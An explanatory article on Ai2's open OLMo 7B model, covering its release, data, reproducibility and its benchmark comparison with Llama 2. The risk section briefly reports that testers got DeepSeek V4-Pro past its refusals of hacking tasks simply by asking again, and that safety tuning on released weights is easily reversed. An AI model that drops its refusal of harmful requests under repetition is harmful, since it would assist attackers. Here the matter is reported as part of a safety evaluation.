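# OLMo 7B (2024): the open language model led by Hannaneh Hajishirzi and Noah Smith

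## Why Ai2 released the whole model and not only its weights

OLMo 7B is a large language model that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, released on 1 February 2024. Developers who let the public download a model usually release little besides the finished model. Ai2 also published the text used to train OLMo 7B, the code for training and testing it, and more than 500 copies of the model saved during training. Hannaneh Hajishirzi and Noah Smith, then senior directors at Ai2 and professors at the University of Washington, led the project. Hajishirzi has since moved to Microsoft. Dirk Groeneveld, an engineer at Ai2, is the first of 43 authors on the paper, *OLMo: Accelerating the Science of Language Models*, which appeared at the 2024 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

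### What there is to release

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, each a word or part of a word, and computes how likely every possible token is to come next. It does this using numbers called parameters, or weights. OLMo 7B has about 7 billion of them. At the start of pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the weights are random and the predictions are useless. The training program compares the predictions with the tokens that came next in a batch of text, adjusts all the weights slightly to make those tokens more likely, and repeats the process with the next batch. Ai2 trained OLMo 7B this way on 2.46 trillion tokens from Dolma, a collection it had assembled mostly from web pages, with smaller amounts of computer code, Reddit posts, scientific papers, books and encyclopedia articles.

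The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with another question, as in a list of exam questions. Developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of example answers, and often on pairs of answers marked as better and worse. Ai2 calls this whole stage adaptation. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights from one moment in training. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers that researchers use to compare models.

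A base model's knowledge and prejudices come from its training text and from how the developers trained it on that text. People can't read from the model's 7 billion weights which text produced which knowledge or prejudice.

### Open by degrees

Groeneveld told the news site TechCrunch at the launch that "open" is "an overloaded term", in an interview quoted in OODA Loop's *AI2 open sources text-generating AI models*. By then developers were using it for releases that had little in common, several of which Groeneveld and colleagues (2024) describe in the paper's introduction. The French company Mistral released the weights of Mixtral 8x7B with a brief report. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 and a long account of how it had tuned the model for chat, but not the pretraining data. MosaicML described the make-up of the data for its MPT models without releasing it, while the makers of Falcon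 released part of theirs. The most open were BLOOM, from the BigScience collaboration, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, which came with training code, checkpoints and data.

Groeneveld and colleagues also credit LLM360, a project of the company Petuum and the university MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi. The project released two fully open models, Amber and CrystalCoder, in December 2023. Most of the entries here come from a comparison of earlier releases in *LLM360* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2023). The OLMo 7B row and the entry for Falcon's data follow Groeneveld and colleagues; Liu and colleagues credit Falcon only with a description of its data.

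| Model | Date | Pretraining tokens (trillions) | Training code | Intermediate checkpoints | Pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Nov 2022 | 0.34 | yes | yes | yes |
| Pythia | Feb 2023 | 0.30 | yes | yes | yes |
| MPT | May 2023 | 1.0 | yes | no | described only |
| Falcon | May 2023 | 1.5 | no | no | in part |
| Llama 2 | Jul 2023 | 2.0 | no | no | no |
| Amber | Dec 2023 | 1.3 | yes | yes | yes |
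| CrystalCoder | Dec 2023 | 1.4 | yes | yes | yes |
| OLMo 7B | Feb 2024 | 2.46 | yes | yes | yes |

Ai2 claimed more in its press release than in the paper. It described the release of data and training code alongside the model as "something no open models of this scale offer today", according to the text reproduced in AIwire's *AI2, The Allen Institute for AI, Releases OLMo 7B* (2024). If scale means the number of parameters, that was wrong. Amber and CrystalCoder have 6.7 billion parameters each, the largest Pythia model has 12 billion and BLOOM has 176 billion. The claim is true only if scale means the amount of training text, of which OLMo 7B had about three quarters more than CrystalCoder. Perhaps Ai2 meant that, since Nathan Lambert, one of the paper's authors, compared models by token count in a launch post on the blog Interconnects. But few readers of a press release would take it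 that way. Ai2 repeated the announcement without the clause in its newsletter, *Welcome, OLMo 7B!* (2024), and VentureBeat corrected its article *Truly open source LLM from AI2 to drive critical shift*, which had at first called OLMo the first truly open-source model.

Groeneveld and colleagues acknowledge that they are "not the only team" to release a whole model, and they present OLMo as narrowing the gap between LLM360's models and the abilities of Llama 2. That gap matters because findings about an outdated model may not carry over to the models people use. Liu and colleagues observe that Pythia, though open, no longer reflected how developers trained models by late 2023, particularly their move to trillions of tokens.

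### The case for open data

"OLMo: Accelerating the Science of Language Models" argues that somebody has to build a strong language model and release everything about it. Researchers need details of a model's data, architecture and development to study what it can do, where it fails, and what biases and risks it carries. The companies with the strongest models stopped disclosing these details as language models became commercially valuable.

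Most of the case for releasing the whole model depends on the data. Suppose a model writes weaker job references for women than for men. Anyone with the weights can measure the difference, but without the data and code, they can only guess whether it came from the web pages, from a filter that removed certain pages, or from the fine-tuning. With the data and code, a researcher can count the relevant passages, remove them, retrain the model and see whether the difference changes. Most universities cannot afford to retrain from scratch, so one use of the checkpoints is to let researchers start from a late one and vary only the training that follows.

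Liu and colleagues had made much the same case two months earlier, with better evidence than Ai2 gave at the launch. Meta had disclosed the mixture of sources behind the first LLaMA model, but not the code that processed them. Other groups rebuilt the dataset from the description, but models trained on the copy still did not fully match LLaMA's benchmark results. Even with a good description of the data, outsiders could not tell what made the difference, though it was presumably something in the processing or the training. Liu and colleagues also tested Amber at each of its 360 checkpoints and found changes that the final weights alone would not have shown. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic and professional subjects, fell at first and only later rose. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, seemed to drift down as training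 went on.

At the launch, Hajishirzi said that studying a model without its training data is like "drug discovery without clinical trials or studying the solar system without a telescope". The clinical trial comparison is not quite right, because a trial measures what a drug does to people, and outsiders can run tests of that kind on any model they can query. Without the training data, they lack something closer to the drug's list of ingredients. Hajishirzi added that the release would finally let researchers study the science of these models, which she called critical to building "safe and trustworthy AI". That may be so, but someone would still have to trace a fault to its cause, find a remedy, and get the developers of closed models to adopt it.

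The questions that Ai2 hoped to open up were more modest. Groeneveld and colleagues name some in the paper, and Ai2's launch post, *OLMo: Open Language Model* (2024), adds a few:

- How does the pretraining data shape a model's abilities, and what does a particular subset of it contribute?
- What difference do the design of the model and its hyperparameters make? (Hyperparameters are settings that developers fix in advance, such as how far each step may shift the weights.)
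- How do different optimization methods, the rules for turning prediction errors into changes of the weights, affect training?
- Why do training runs become unstable, and would other ways of pretraining work better?

Model builders ask these questions to learn why some training runs turn out better than others. None is about safety as such, though answers to the question about data would help anyone studying bias.

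In the press release, Smith said that AI had once been an open field with an active research community, but that the work moved behind closed doors as models grew, became expensive and turned into products. A comparison by Liu and colleagues supports his account of the timing. They check each release for seven things, including the code, the checkpoints, the data and the order in which the data was used in training. EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX had all seven in April 2022, and so did Pythia in February 2023. Llama 2 had one in July 2023. Mistral's first model, that September, and Yi, that November, had none. It is harder to tell from the comparison why developers released less, since fear of lawsuits over the training text would produce the same pattern as commercial secrecy.

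Ai2 also argued that releasing the whole model would reduce duplicated computation and the resulting emissions, because other groups would not have to pretrain their own models in order to study one. Groeneveld and colleagues estimate that pretraining their 7-billion-parameter models took 239 megawatt-hours. The energy saved by the release depends on how many groups would otherwise have trained their own model, and nobody has counted them.

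Ai2 has since kept much the same position. When OpenAI released open-weight models in 2025, Hajishirzi welcomed them but, according to GeekWire's *Open-weight debate*, thought they were not nearly open enough. In *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), Ai2 restates its case with examples it did not have in 2024. In one, researchers at Arb Research and several universities used the training data and checkpoints of Olmo 3, a later model, to show that paraphrased copies of benchmark questions can inflate a model's apparent progress. Ai2 chose the examples itself, but the researchers probably could not have done this study with weights alone.

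### The argument over risk

An open release is available to everyone, including people who might misuse it. VentureBeat's launch report mentioned an opinion piece then circulating from the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, "Open-Source AI Is Uniquely Dangerous". Groeneveld and colleagues briefly addressed the risk of misuse when discussing licensing in the first version of the paper. They called it "relatively low" because OLMo had no chat tuning, and people had mostly used such models as scientific artifacts rather than products. They added that other developers had released comparable models on very permissive terms over the previous year, so a stricter license for OLMo would not remove the risk from the field.

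The remark about chatbots was weak from the start because it described what people had done with base models, not what they could do with them. Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, and anyone with the weights can do it. By the third version of the paper, Ai2 was releasing its own chat model, but the remark remained, most likely because nobody had thought to remove it. The June 2024 version drops the remark and concedes that the models could do harm. It justifies the release by pointing to comparable models already available under permissive terms and expressing the hope that openness speeds up work on reducing the harms.

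The hardest objection to answer is that a release cannot be undone. Stanford CRFM, a university center that studies such models, lists several distinctive properties of open models: they benefit science and transparency, but developers cannot take back the weights or monitor their use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made the same point in 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A company that serves a closed model through its own interface can watch for misuse, ban users, repair a failed safeguard or withdraw the model. It permanently loses those options once the weights are public. A model trained to refuse harmful requests keeps that training after it is downloaded, but whoever holds the weights can often reverse it easily. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by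 asking again a few times. AISI concludes that open release of models with dangerous abilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Ai2 published OLMo's base model alongside the tuned one, so a user who wants the untuned behavior can download the base model instead of trying to reverse the tuning. Groeneveld and colleagues tested the effect of tuning with prompts written to draw out hateful text, and a classifier marked 81.4 percent of the base model's responses as toxic, compared with 1.7 percent after the full adaptation.

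The June 2024 reply that comparable models already existed is an argument about marginal risk, meaning the harm that first became possible on 1 February 2024. It seems right for OLMo 7B. Llama 2, Falcon and MPT were already available to download and about as capable, so someone with bad intentions gained almost nothing from one more model. But the argument holds only because OLMo 7B was not ahead of the others. A developer whose open model would be the most capable yet cannot use it, although every later developer can cite that model once it is released. AISI found that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on hacking tasks, a narrower gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. With a gap this short, dangerous capabilities in today's closed models may soon appear in an open model, and its developer would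 have no comparable open model to cite.

The hope that openness speeds up mitigation has some support from the other side. AISI accepts that certain kinds of safety research need access to the weights, and does such research itself. But a fix changes only the copies whose owners choose to install it, and the people most likely to misuse a model have the least reason to do so. This part of the reply therefore offers a benefit to weigh against the harm, but doesn't solve the problem that released weights can't be recalled.

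The objection applies least to what set Ai2 apart, which was its release of the training data, logs and intermediate checkpoints. These are mainly useful to someone who wants to understand the model, or who has the money to train another. Someone who wants to misuse a model needs the weights, which Meta and Mistral were also releasing. A person could accept everything AISI says about weights and still want companies to disclose more about their data.

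The two sides of the dispute have different ideas about who is likely to do the damage. In Interconnects' *Why I build open language models*, Lambert attributes much of the passion for open AI to a fear of negligent developers releasing powerful systems without oversight, more than to a fear of "bad actors". AISI is worried about the bad actors. Publishing everything is a sensible response to negligence because outsiders can check the work, but it does little against bad actors. In its 2026 essay, Ai2 again warns about knowledge of AI ending up in a few hands, but does not discuss misuse.

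## How to trace and repeat OLMo's training

To check Ai2's work, or to change one part of it and see what happens, an outsider has to find the right files and fit them together correctly. The release has these parts:

| Part | Files |
|---|---|
| Final weights | OLMo 7B, OLMo 7B-Twin-2T and the smaller OLMo 1B |
| Checkpoints | More than 500 for each model, one every 1,000 training steps |
| Training text | Dolma, the tools that built it, and WIMBD, a tool for analyzing it |
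| Order of the text | One file for each pass through the data |
| Training code | The program and the configuration file for each run |
| Evaluation code | Catwalk for benchmark tasks, Paloma for text prediction |
| Training logs | Prediction error, test scores and speed throughout each run |
| Chat models | Two tuned versions of OLMo 7B, with the tuning code, Open Instruct |

The code and weights carry the Apache 2.0 license, which allows commercial use. Groeneveld and colleagues also explicitly allow people to train other models on OLMo's output, which some developers forbid.

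The June 2024 instructions for OLMo 7B have become harder to find. Ai2 has marked its original code repository as out of date and no longer active, and the front page now covers only OLMo 2, but the older instructions are still in the repository's history.

### Choosing a run

Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 7B* shows that the four 7-billion-parameter variants in the launch post come from two runs with the same architecture. The launch post had described them as having different architectures, optimizers and hardware. Three belong to the OLMo 7B run: a checkpoint at 2 trillion tokens, another at 2.46 trillion, and the final model, which was trained for 1,000 more steps. The fourth is the end of the Twin run, which stopped at 2 trillion tokens.

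Ai2 trained OLMo 7B on 216 NVIDIA A100s from MosaicML and the Twin on AMD chips in LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, to test whether its code worked equally well on both. By 2 trillion tokens the two models had nearly identical benchmark scores, so a researcher with either kind of chip can use the code with some confidence.

The comparison is weaker as a test of whether the training can be repeated. The runs used slightly different batch sizes, and only the Twin had "fast spikes", sudden jumps in prediction error from which it soon recovered. In the notes to *OLMo-7B-Twin-2T*, the public log of that run, Ai2 attributed the spikes to a bad random initialization of the model's weights. But Lambert had written on Interconnects at the launch that all four variants had the same initialization, perhaps meaning the same method of drawing the random numbers. Anyone using the two runs to isolate the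 effect of hardware should compare their configuration files first.

OLMo 1B is the cheapest to experiment with, and Ai2's instructions show how to train it on a single machine with eight GPUs. It is not simply a small OLMo 7B, though. Ai2 trained it on the whole of Dolma 1.5, about 3 trillion tokens, and trained OLMo 7B on a sample. (Groeneveld and colleagues give 2 trillion tokens for the 1B model, but the model card and the repository both give 3 trillion.)

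### Getting the right version of Dolma

Groeneveld and colleagues give this breakdown of Dolma:

| Source | Kind of text | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | web pages | 2,006 |
| The Stack | computer code | 342 |
| C4 | web pages | 174 |
| Reddit | social media | 80 |
| peS2o | scientific papers | 57 |
| Project Gutenberg | books | 5.2 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | encyclopedic | 3.7 |
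| Total | | 2,668 |

Web pages make up 2,180 billion of Dolma's tokens, or 82 percent. Ai2 usually describes Dolma as having 3 trillion tokens because the Llama models' tokenizer splits the full dataset into smaller pieces, producing 3,059 billion tokens.

Ai2 built the collection in six stages. It selected English text, filtered out low-quality documents, removed personal information and hateful content, deleted duplicates, mixed the sources, and converted the result to tokens. It released the tools for every stage and kept each source separate, so a researcher can alter one filter or leave out one source.

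The table's byte and document counts match those that Ai2's *Dolma* page lists for version 1.6, but Ai2 trained OLMo 7B on a sample of version 1.5, so the table does not exactly describe the model's training data. The sample has about 1.9 trillion tokens, which the paper rounds to 2 trillion, and Groeneveld and colleagues put the share from Common Crawl at 88.8 percent. To find the exact share of Reddit posts or code, a researcher will have to count it in the sample.

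OLMo 7B needs the version of Dolma labeled `v1_5-sample`, but the default download is version 1.7. Ai2 made that version for a later model, OLMo 1.7-7B, with new sources, stricter quality filtering and more aggressive removal of near-duplicates. David Hall's *Olmo 7B Replication* reported an outside attempt to repeat the training that used Dolma 1.7 and a different normalization method. Because of those differences, its results can't establish whether Ai2's recipe produces Ai2's model.

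The compressed sample is a 2.9-terabyte download. In August 2026 Ai2 still had the list of download links on Hugging Face, the website that hosts its models and data. The script for loading Dolma needs a version of Hugging Face's `datasets` library older than 4.0, according to a warning in the code of Oumi, a toolkit for training models. Researchers can avoid the script by downloading the files directly.

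Ai2 first released Dolma in August 2023 under its own ImpACT license, which prohibited uses such as military applications and surveillance. Users had to fill in a form with their contact details and intended use, according to Maginative's *Allen Institute Unveils Dolma, Largest Open Training Dataset for Large Language Models*. A reader of Interconnects was still complaining about the form when OLMo launched. Ai2's *Making a switch*, dated 15 April 2024, announced that Dolma was moving to ODC-BY, a license that mainly requires people who redistribute the data to credit the source. Ai2 explained that researchers had been using Dolma in ways it hadn't expected, such as guessing what closed models had trained on, and needed more flexible terms. Users must still respect the terms of the original sources.

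### Finding the text between two checkpoints

Ai2 joined the documents end to end, with a marker after each, and cut the result into sequences of 2,048 tokens. A sequence can therefore start in the middle of one document and finish in the middle of another. Ai2 then shuffled the sequences and saved the order. At each step of the OLMo 7B run, the training program took the next 2,160 sequences, so the arithmetic is simple:

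- 2,160 × 2,048 = 4,423,680 tokens per step
- 2.46 trillion ÷ 4,423,680 ≈ 556,000 steps
- one checkpoint every 1,000 steps ≈ 556 checkpoints, each 4.42 billion tokens after the last

Suppose the model can't do some task at step 100,000 but can at step 101,000. By step 100,000 it had trained on 100,000 × 2,160 = 216 million sequences. The sequences for the next 1,000 steps are at positions 216,000,000 to 218,159,999 in the order file, counting from zero. Ai2 supplies a short program that takes a batch number, here 100,000 to 100,999, and returns that batch's tokens, which the tokenizer turns back into text. The researcher can then search these 4.42 billion tokens for examples of the task. Finding some would not prove that they caused the change, since it may also have depended on all the earlier training data, but the researcher could remove them and train again.

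Finding the data used at a given step requires the correct batch size. Groeneveld and colleagues give it as 2,048 sequences for all the smaller models in one passage, but as 2,160 for OLMo 7B in a table. The checkpoint names show that 2,160 is correct, since the one for step 556,000 includes a count of 2,460 billion tokens, which fits only that batch size. A researcher who used 2,048 to find the data for step 100,000 would start 11.2 million sequences too early, in text that the model had read more than 5,000 steps before. For the Twin, 2,048 is correct, according to the configuration in Ai2's *OLMo-7B-Twin-2T* (2024). The larger batch probably suited the NVIDIA cluster because it gives each of 216 chips exactly ten sequences.

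OLMo 7B also trained on part of its data twice. The sample ran out at about 2 trillion tokens, so Ai2 reshuffled it and began a second pass, which lasted roughly another half trillion. Tracing a step from the second pass requires the second order file, with steps counted from the start of that pass. Groeneveld and colleagues cited earlier research in expecting the repetition to make a negligible difference. That may be true of benchmark scores, but someone studying which passages a model memorizes should separate the text used once in training from the text used twice.

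The numbers in the order file refer to the tokenized files listed in the run's configuration, so the raw text of Dolma is not enough. The configuration gives private storage addresses that require a key, but Ai2 provides instructions for converting each address to a public one.

### What the weights belong to

OLMo 7B is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers and passes the lists through 32 layers. In each layer, 32 attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network processes each list separately. Ai2 chose settings that trained quickly on its hardware with little risk of spikes or of a slow drift into failure. It followed recent models such as Llama and PaLM in most respects:

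- **No bias terms.** Many networks add a learned constant after each multiplication by the weights. Ai2 left these out to make training more stable.
- **Non-parametric layer norm.** Layer norm keeps the numbers in a reasonable range by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Most models then multiply the results by learned values, and often add others. OLMo does neither. Groeneveld and colleagues believed this was the safest option, and it was the fastest of those they considered.
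- **SwiGLU.** The small network in each layer computes two sets of values and uses one to scale the other, so it can let some signals through and suppress others. Each set has 11,008 values. The usual rule of 8/3 times 4,096 gives about 10,923, and Ai2 rounded up to a multiple of 128 because GPUs handle such sizes faster.
- **Rotary positions.** To keep track of word order, the attention heads rotate each token's numbers by an angle that depends on its position. The match between two tokens then depends on how far apart they are.

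Groeneveld and colleagues support their choice of SwiGLU and rotary position embeddings mostly by citing models that already used them. They report no experiment showing how much either contributed to OLMo 7B.

Errors in the published tables could mislead anyone rebuilding the model. In one table, Groeneveld and colleagues misprint the model's hidden size, 4,096, as 4,086, which can't be divided equally among 32 attention heads. The model card gives both 0.95 and 0.99 for a setting that controls how long past gradients affect the optimizer, while the paper gives 0.95. The configuration file saved with each checkpoint is safer to follow than the paper or the model card.

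### Changing one thing and resuming

Ai2 published the checkpoints in two forms. One of them, on Hugging Face, is meant for running or fine-tuning the model. In May 2025 Ai2 still had the final weights there, in a 27.6-gigabyte file, along with `revisions.txt`, a list of checkpoint names. Copying a name from the list is better than working it out. In *No revisions.txt file*, ahmedsqrd, a user of OLMo 1.7-7B, guessed that the name of the checkpoint at step 10,000 would include 42 billion tokens, but Ai2 had written 41, so loading failed. Ai2 also lost a few of OLMo 7B's checkpoints because of an error. The later conversion for newer software, which has its own model card, covers only the final model, so the intermediate checkpoints still require Ai2's older package.

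To continue pretraining as Ai2 would have, a researcher needs the checkpoints listed in Ai2's code repository. These include the optimizer state, a running record of recent corrections to every weight. Without it, the optimizer restarts with no history, and any change in the model's behavior might come from the restart rather than the experiment.

The effect of new text also depends on when it is added, because the learning rate, which sets how far each step can move the weights, is higher early in the run than late. Ai2 raised the rate over the first 5,000 steps to a peak of 0.0003, then lowered it linearly to a tenth of that. After step 556,000, it trained for 1,000 more steps while reducing the rate to zero.

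To find out what the model learned from a set of medical articles, a researcher could load the last checkpoint before the articles appear, replace those sequences with others of the same length, and resume training with everything else unchanged. They should also resume once without the replacement, since different hardware can produce slightly different weights from the same data. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a similar experiment on OLMo 2 1B that inserted documents into an official run and used Ai2's own model as the control.

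Ai2's first complete run of a 7B model took 35 days, Groeneveld recalled in a later Interconnects podcast. At that pace, a short experiment of 1,000 training steps would take about an hour and a half on a cluster of the same size.

### Testing the changed model

During training, Ai2 tested the model every 1,000 steps and used these early scores to choose between designs and data mixtures. A researcher can run the same tests on a changed model, and use Catwalk and Paloma for more thorough tests.

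A modified model should be compared with a checkpoint from the same point in the learning-rate schedule. Scores on many tasks jumped in the final 1,000 steps, as the learning rate fell to zero. If someone resumes training from step 500,000 with a change and stops at step 556,000, the result will score worse than the final OLMo 7B even if the change did no harm. It should be compared with the checkpoint `step556000-tokens2460B` instead.

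Small details of scoring can also affect the results. For the main benchmarks, the evaluation code ranks the possible answers by the probability the model assigns them. Groeneveld and colleagues chose for each task whether and how to adjust for an answer's length or how common it is. Ai2 initially published scores for Llama and Llama 2 that were slightly too low because its code put an extra space before each answer.

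New training text can also make the Paloma results unreliable. Ai2 removed every document that shared a paragraph with Paloma's test material, and a researcher who adds documents has to run the same check on them.

### Energy and carbon

Groeneveld and colleagues estimate that the two 7B training runs used 239 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitted 69.78 tonnes of carbon dioxide. They measured the power draw of one machine throughout training and multiplied it by the number of machines. The NVIDIA run, in Australia, used 104 megawatt-hours and accounts for all the estimated emissions. The AMD run used 135 megawatt-hours on the LUMI supercomputer, which runs on hydroelectric power that they count as carbon-free. With a small allowance for hydroelectric emissions, the AMD run would add 3.54 tonnes.

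*OLMo: Accelerating the Science of Language Models* describes the 239 megawatt-hours as including a 10 percent overhead for running the data center, but its table implies that they don't. The GPU figures before overhead, 104 and 135, already add up to 239. With the overhead, the total is about 263 megawatt-hours. The emissions figure does include the overhead. Multiplying 104 megawatt-hours by 1.1 for overhead and by 0.610 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour for Australian electricity gives 69.78 tonnes. The model card lists 75.05 tonnes for the same run because Ai2 used a higher figure for Australian electricity there, 0.656.

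These totals exclude debugging, trial runs and chip manufacturing. The same table lists 74 megawatt-hours and 31 tonnes for Llama 2 7B.

### What came late and what never came

Ai2 left the training logs and chat models out of the first day's release and promised them for later. It posted the Twin's log on 6 February. It has since edited the launch post, which now lists the chat models as released but still describes them further down as coming soon.

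Groeneveld and colleagues did not document the runs that diverged, in which the prediction error grew out of control. This is a serious omission in a project meant to help others learn to train models, because a failed run can show which choices to avoid. On the podcast, Ai2's researchers recalled how useful they had found Meta's long logs of everything that went wrong with OPT, an earlier model.

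The largest failure was a model that Ai2 had announced. In February 2024, Groeneveld and colleagues listed a 65-billion-parameter OLMo as still training. In April, Ai2's *OLMo 1.7–7B* (2024) mentioned an "upcoming 70 billion parameter model", presumably the same project. According to the podcast, the 70B run stalled after about 1.3 or 1.4 trillion tokens. Spikes became more frequent, and the gradient norm, a measure of how strongly each batch pushes on the weights, kept slowly rising. Whenever it reached 0.4, the run diverged. Lowering the learning rate or enlarging the batches only delayed this.

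Ai2 found milder forms of both problems in its 7B model, where it could test a fix in about 12 hours. It compared its setup with LLM360's Amber, which had neither problem, and changed one or two things at a time until training ran smoothly. One cause was the method for setting the initial weights, which had looked better than the alternative over the first 100 or 200 billion tokens and caused trouble only much later. Ai2 applied these lessons to OLMo 2, whose largest version has 32 billion parameters, according to Ai2's announcement, *OLMo 2 32B*.

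## How OLMo 7B compared with Llama 2

Ai2 most wanted OLMo 7B to match Meta's Llama 2, which came in a version of almost the same size. Ai2's launch post called OLMo 7B a "compelling and strong alternative" to Llama 2, and the first version of the paper reported averages of 71.6 for OLMo and 68.4 for Llama 2 over nine benchmarks. Within four weeks, Llama 2 was ahead. Deciding which result to believe requires knowing how base models are tested on multiple-choice questions.

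### Turning probabilities into a score

Ai2 used zero-shot evaluation for these nine tasks, meaning that the prompt contained no worked examples. A base model asked to write an answer may well write something else, so Ai2 had the model score the possible answers instead. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a later Ai2 standard for testing base models, gives the example of a school science question about whether the Earth's core is mostly basalt, iron, magma or quartz. The evaluation code places each answer after the question in turn and has the model compute how probable that text is. The highest-ranked answer counts as the model's choice.

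Raw probability favors short answers, because every extra token multiplies the total by another number below one. Groeneveld and colleagues therefore picked one of three rules for each task:

| Rule | Quantity the code ranks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | log-probability of the answer after the question | BoolQ, COPA, SciQ |
| Per token | the same, divided by the number of tokens | HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande |
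| Unconditional | the same, minus the answer's log-probability without the question | ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA |

Suppose a model gives a one-token answer a probability of 10 percent and a two-token answer 4 percent. With no adjustment, the one-token answer is chosen. With per-token scoring, the two-token answer is chosen because it averages 20 percent per token (the square root of 0.04). For the unconditional rule, suppose that without the question the one-token answer has a probability of 5 percent and the two-token answer 0.01 percent. The question makes the one-token answer twice as likely and the two-token answer 400 times as likely, so the two-token answer is chosen again.

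The same rule applies to every model on a given task, so the choice of rule doesn't obviously favor any model, but it can change the scores a lot. On ARC-Easy, the unconditional rule didn't give the best result for any of the 15 models that Gu and colleagues tested.

### The extra space

By 28 February 2024, the paper listed scores of 69.3 for OLMo and 70.5 for Llama 2. Ai2 had cut the tasks from nine to eight by dropping COPA, a test of cause and effect, and had also rescored the Llama models without the extra space before each answer. With the space, the models were rating slightly odd text that would seldom have appeared in training, and the effect was worse for some answers than for others.

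The old scores come from Ai2's original model card, and the new ones come from Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 7B April 2024* (2024), which still includes COPA. The eight-task averages are calculated from these scores.

| Task | OLMo 7B | Llama 2 at launch | Llama 2 rescored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 48.5 | 39.8 | 48.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 65.4 | 57.7 | 69.5 |
| BoolQ | 73.4 | 73.5 | 80.2 |
| HellaSwag | 76.4 | 74.5 | 76.8 |
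| OpenBookQA | 50.4 | 48.4 | 48.4 |
| PIQA | 78.4 | 76.4 | 76.7 |
| SciQ | 93.8 | 90.8 | 94.5 |
| WinoGrande | 67.9 | 67.3 | 69.4 |
| **Average of eight** | **69.3** | **66.05** | **70.5** |
| COPA | 90.0 | 87.0 | 86.0 |
| **Average of nine** | **71.6** | **68.4** | **72.2** |

The rescoring caused the reversal. If Ai2 had only dropped COPA, OLMo would have kept a lead of more than three points. If it had rescored the tasks but kept COPA, Llama 2 would have led by 72.2 to 71.6. Dropping COPA hurt OLMo, which did better on it than Llama 2, so the change doesn't suggest that Ai2 chose tasks to favor its own model.

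A footnote in the launch post describes the old Llama numbers as "slightly lower", which understates an error of nearly 12 points on ARC-Easy. Ai2 still listed the uncorrected 68.4 on the OLMo 7B model card in November 2024, seven months after publishing the correct figures on the card for its successor. A model card that gives Llama 2 a score of 57.7 on ARC-Easy is using the old numbers.

OLMo's 1.2-point deficit probably doesn't matter very much. BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and ARC-Easy account for all of it, and OLMo is slightly ahead on the other six tasks. Gu and colleagues put the standard error of a single task's score at about one to two points for models like these. Averaging over eight tasks reduces the error, but a different sample of questions could still shrink the gap or close it.

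Llama 2 also scored higher in a different test setup, which is better evidence that it was the stronger model. Gu and colleagues put five worked examples in each prompt and used a partly different set of ten tasks, and got 65.3 for OLMo 7B and 69.0 for Llama 2. OLMo scored higher only on PIQA, a test of everyday physical sense. On ARC-Challenge, where the two had tied at 48.5, Llama 2 led by 54.2 to 46.4. Llama 2 seems to make better use of worked examples, which a zero-shot test can't measure.

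In the June 2024 version of the paper, Ai2 changed its description of OLMo in the abstract from "state-of-the-art" to "competitive", but left "state-of-the-art" in the conclusion. "Competitive" is fair, and "state-of-the-art" might be defensible if it refers only to fully open models, since OLMo beat Pythia by about six points on the eight tasks. Among the seven 7B models in the table, OLMo came fifth, behind Llama 2, Falcon, MPT and the first LLaMA.

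### MMLU and the lettered answers

The gap looks much wider outside the core set. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Ai2 lists 28.3 for OLMo 7B and 45.0 for Llama 2. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, OLMo scored 8.5 and Llama 2 scored 12.0.

The launch post says that OLMo is "slightly behind" on tasks such as MMLU. This is wrong as a description of the scores, because Llama 2 scored 20 points above guessing and OLMo scored barely three points above it.

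But the scores may be a poor guide to what OLMo knew. In the usual version of MMLU, the prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D, and the code checks which letter the model finds most probable. A model can associate the Earth's core with iron and still have no idea that it should produce the letter next to "iron". Gu and colleagues ran MMLU both in this way and by ranking the text of the answers, as in Ai2's core tasks:

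| Model | Choosing a letter | Ranking the answer text |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 28.3 | 40.5 |
| Falcon 7B | 28.0 | 42.1 |
| MPT 7B | 30.0 | 40.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 46.2 | 44.4 |
| OLMo 1.7-7B | 54.4 | 42.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 55.8 | 47.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0 | 50.3 |

Llama 2's lead over OLMo 7B falls from 17.9 points to 3.9, so the format accounts for nearly four-fifths of it. The true difference in knowledge is perhaps a little larger than 3.9, because ranking the text tends to understate strong models. (Some questions can't work that way at all, such as those with "none of the above" among the options.)

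The fine-tuning results support the same conclusion. OLMo's MMLU score in the lettered format rose from 28.3 to 47.3 after the model was trained on example answers. A short round of fine-tuning could easily have taught it how to use a lettered list, but is very unlikely to have taught it that much law, medicine and history.

So "slightly behind" is a decent description of OLMo's knowledge. But the launch post didn't include this evidence, and anyone who gave the base model a lettered test in February 2024 would have got answers close to guesses. The problem faded as developers' training data changed. By *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Ai2 was testing MMLU only with letters, because all the models it was comparing did better that way.

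Groeneveld and colleagues tested the models on six further tasks, where OLMo came first of seven overall, with 47.5 against 45.7 for Llama 2. They rightly warn against relying on this result, because scores on these tasks fluctuated during training and some models gave the same answer to every question. OLMo and the first LLaMA got identical scores on two of the six, 68.4 on one and 56.3 on the other, presumably because both gave the same answer throughout.

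### Predicting ordinary text

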